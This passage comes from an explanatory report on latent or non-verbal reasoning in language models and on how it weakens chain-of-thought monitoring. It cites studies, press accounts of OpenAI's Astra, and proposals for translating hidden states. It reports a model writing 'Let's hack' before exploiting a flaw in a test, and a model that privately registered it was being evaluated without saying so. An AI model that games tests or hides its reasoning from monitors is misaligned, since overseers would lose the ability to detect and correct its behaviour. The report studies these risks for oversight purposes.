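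| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | 90.8 | 144 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

On MATH-500, reasoning in symbols nearly matched written reasoning with less than a tenth of the tokens. On the harder AIME problems, the model still produced 3,438 tokens on average. At most 128 of these can be symbols, so the model probably did much of its reasoning in ordinary text within the response.

The order of the symbols matters, since shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.8 points, compared with 11.0 for shuffling the steps of written reasoning. Ramji and colleagues also found that the model used a few symbols far more often than the rest, as people do with words. They see this as a sign of a learned "reasoning language" and suggest that monitors could analyse it, but they leave the meaning of individual symbols to future work.

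The same symbol may mean different things in different problems. In the first round of training, the symbols were chosen at random, so the choice of symbol carried no information about the solution. Any information that reached the answer had to pass through the hidden states at those positions, which depend on the question as well as the symbol. A log of the symbols would help researchers repeat a run or swap one symbol for another, but they would probably still need to read the hidden states to interpret the symbols.

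### What oversight would lose

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several laboratories and institutes, argues for preserving models' written reasoning. A monitor can search that reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this can work. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, though training could remove this tendency. Second, they have to write it out when a task is hard enough. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, and only a written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the text.

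Latent reasoning weakens the second reason, which is why Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile. Coconut bypasses the text entirely. A looped model still writes a word after each set of passes, but it can do more between words. Without written steps, the looped model Huginn solved only 3.1 per cent of GSM8K problems with four passes and 4.9 per cent with 32, and increasing the passes to 256 didn't help. It solved 24.9 per cent when it wrote out the steps, or 38.1 per cent under more lenient marking. Huginn therefore still had to write out its reasoning, but a larger looped model might not.

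Written reasoning is also an incomplete record. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an audit in which Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders to Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, the model declined to blackmail an engineer and never wrote that the situation might be a test, but the autoencoder's explanations mentioned a "safety evaluation context". The explanations indicated awareness of being tested more than 5 per cent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's written reasoning hardly mentioned it in most of them. These rates are uncertain because such explanations can contain invented details. Still, reading hidden states could be useful even for models that reason in words.

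Such readings might also replace some of the written reasoning that is lost when a model reasons in latent tokens. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text that a monitor can check. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning behind the answer) separately. A translation could score well on both even if the decoder invented a plausible solution, so researchers would also have to check it against the model's behaviour.

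Current methods are far from meeting this need. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a trace for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, and a monitor is most needed when something goes wrong. Their models also had not been trained to conceal their reasoning.

### What is known about leading developers

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in vectors instead of words. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), calls the technique "recurrent depth", the term Geiping and colleagues use for their design. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may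 be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

These accounts come from press reporting, not a technical description by OpenAI. They don't establish how many layers Astra repeats, how often it repeats them or how much of its reasoning it still writes as text. These details determine how much of the reasoning a monitor could no longer read. The lens studies of looped models stop at 3.5 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone could read Astra's hidden states.

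Inc. Russia describes a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to this second-hand account, newer models are increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing detailed intermediate steps. OpenAI attributes the change to architecture, training methods, greater capability and efforts to save computation. The account also cites earlier OpenAI work in which a smaller model that wrote out long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation.

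Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers weigh the loss of monitoring before adopting a latent reasoning architecture, and explain their decision in the model's system card, the safety document published at release. Korbak's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the paper gives their personal views and doesn't commit the companies to avoiding latent reasoning.
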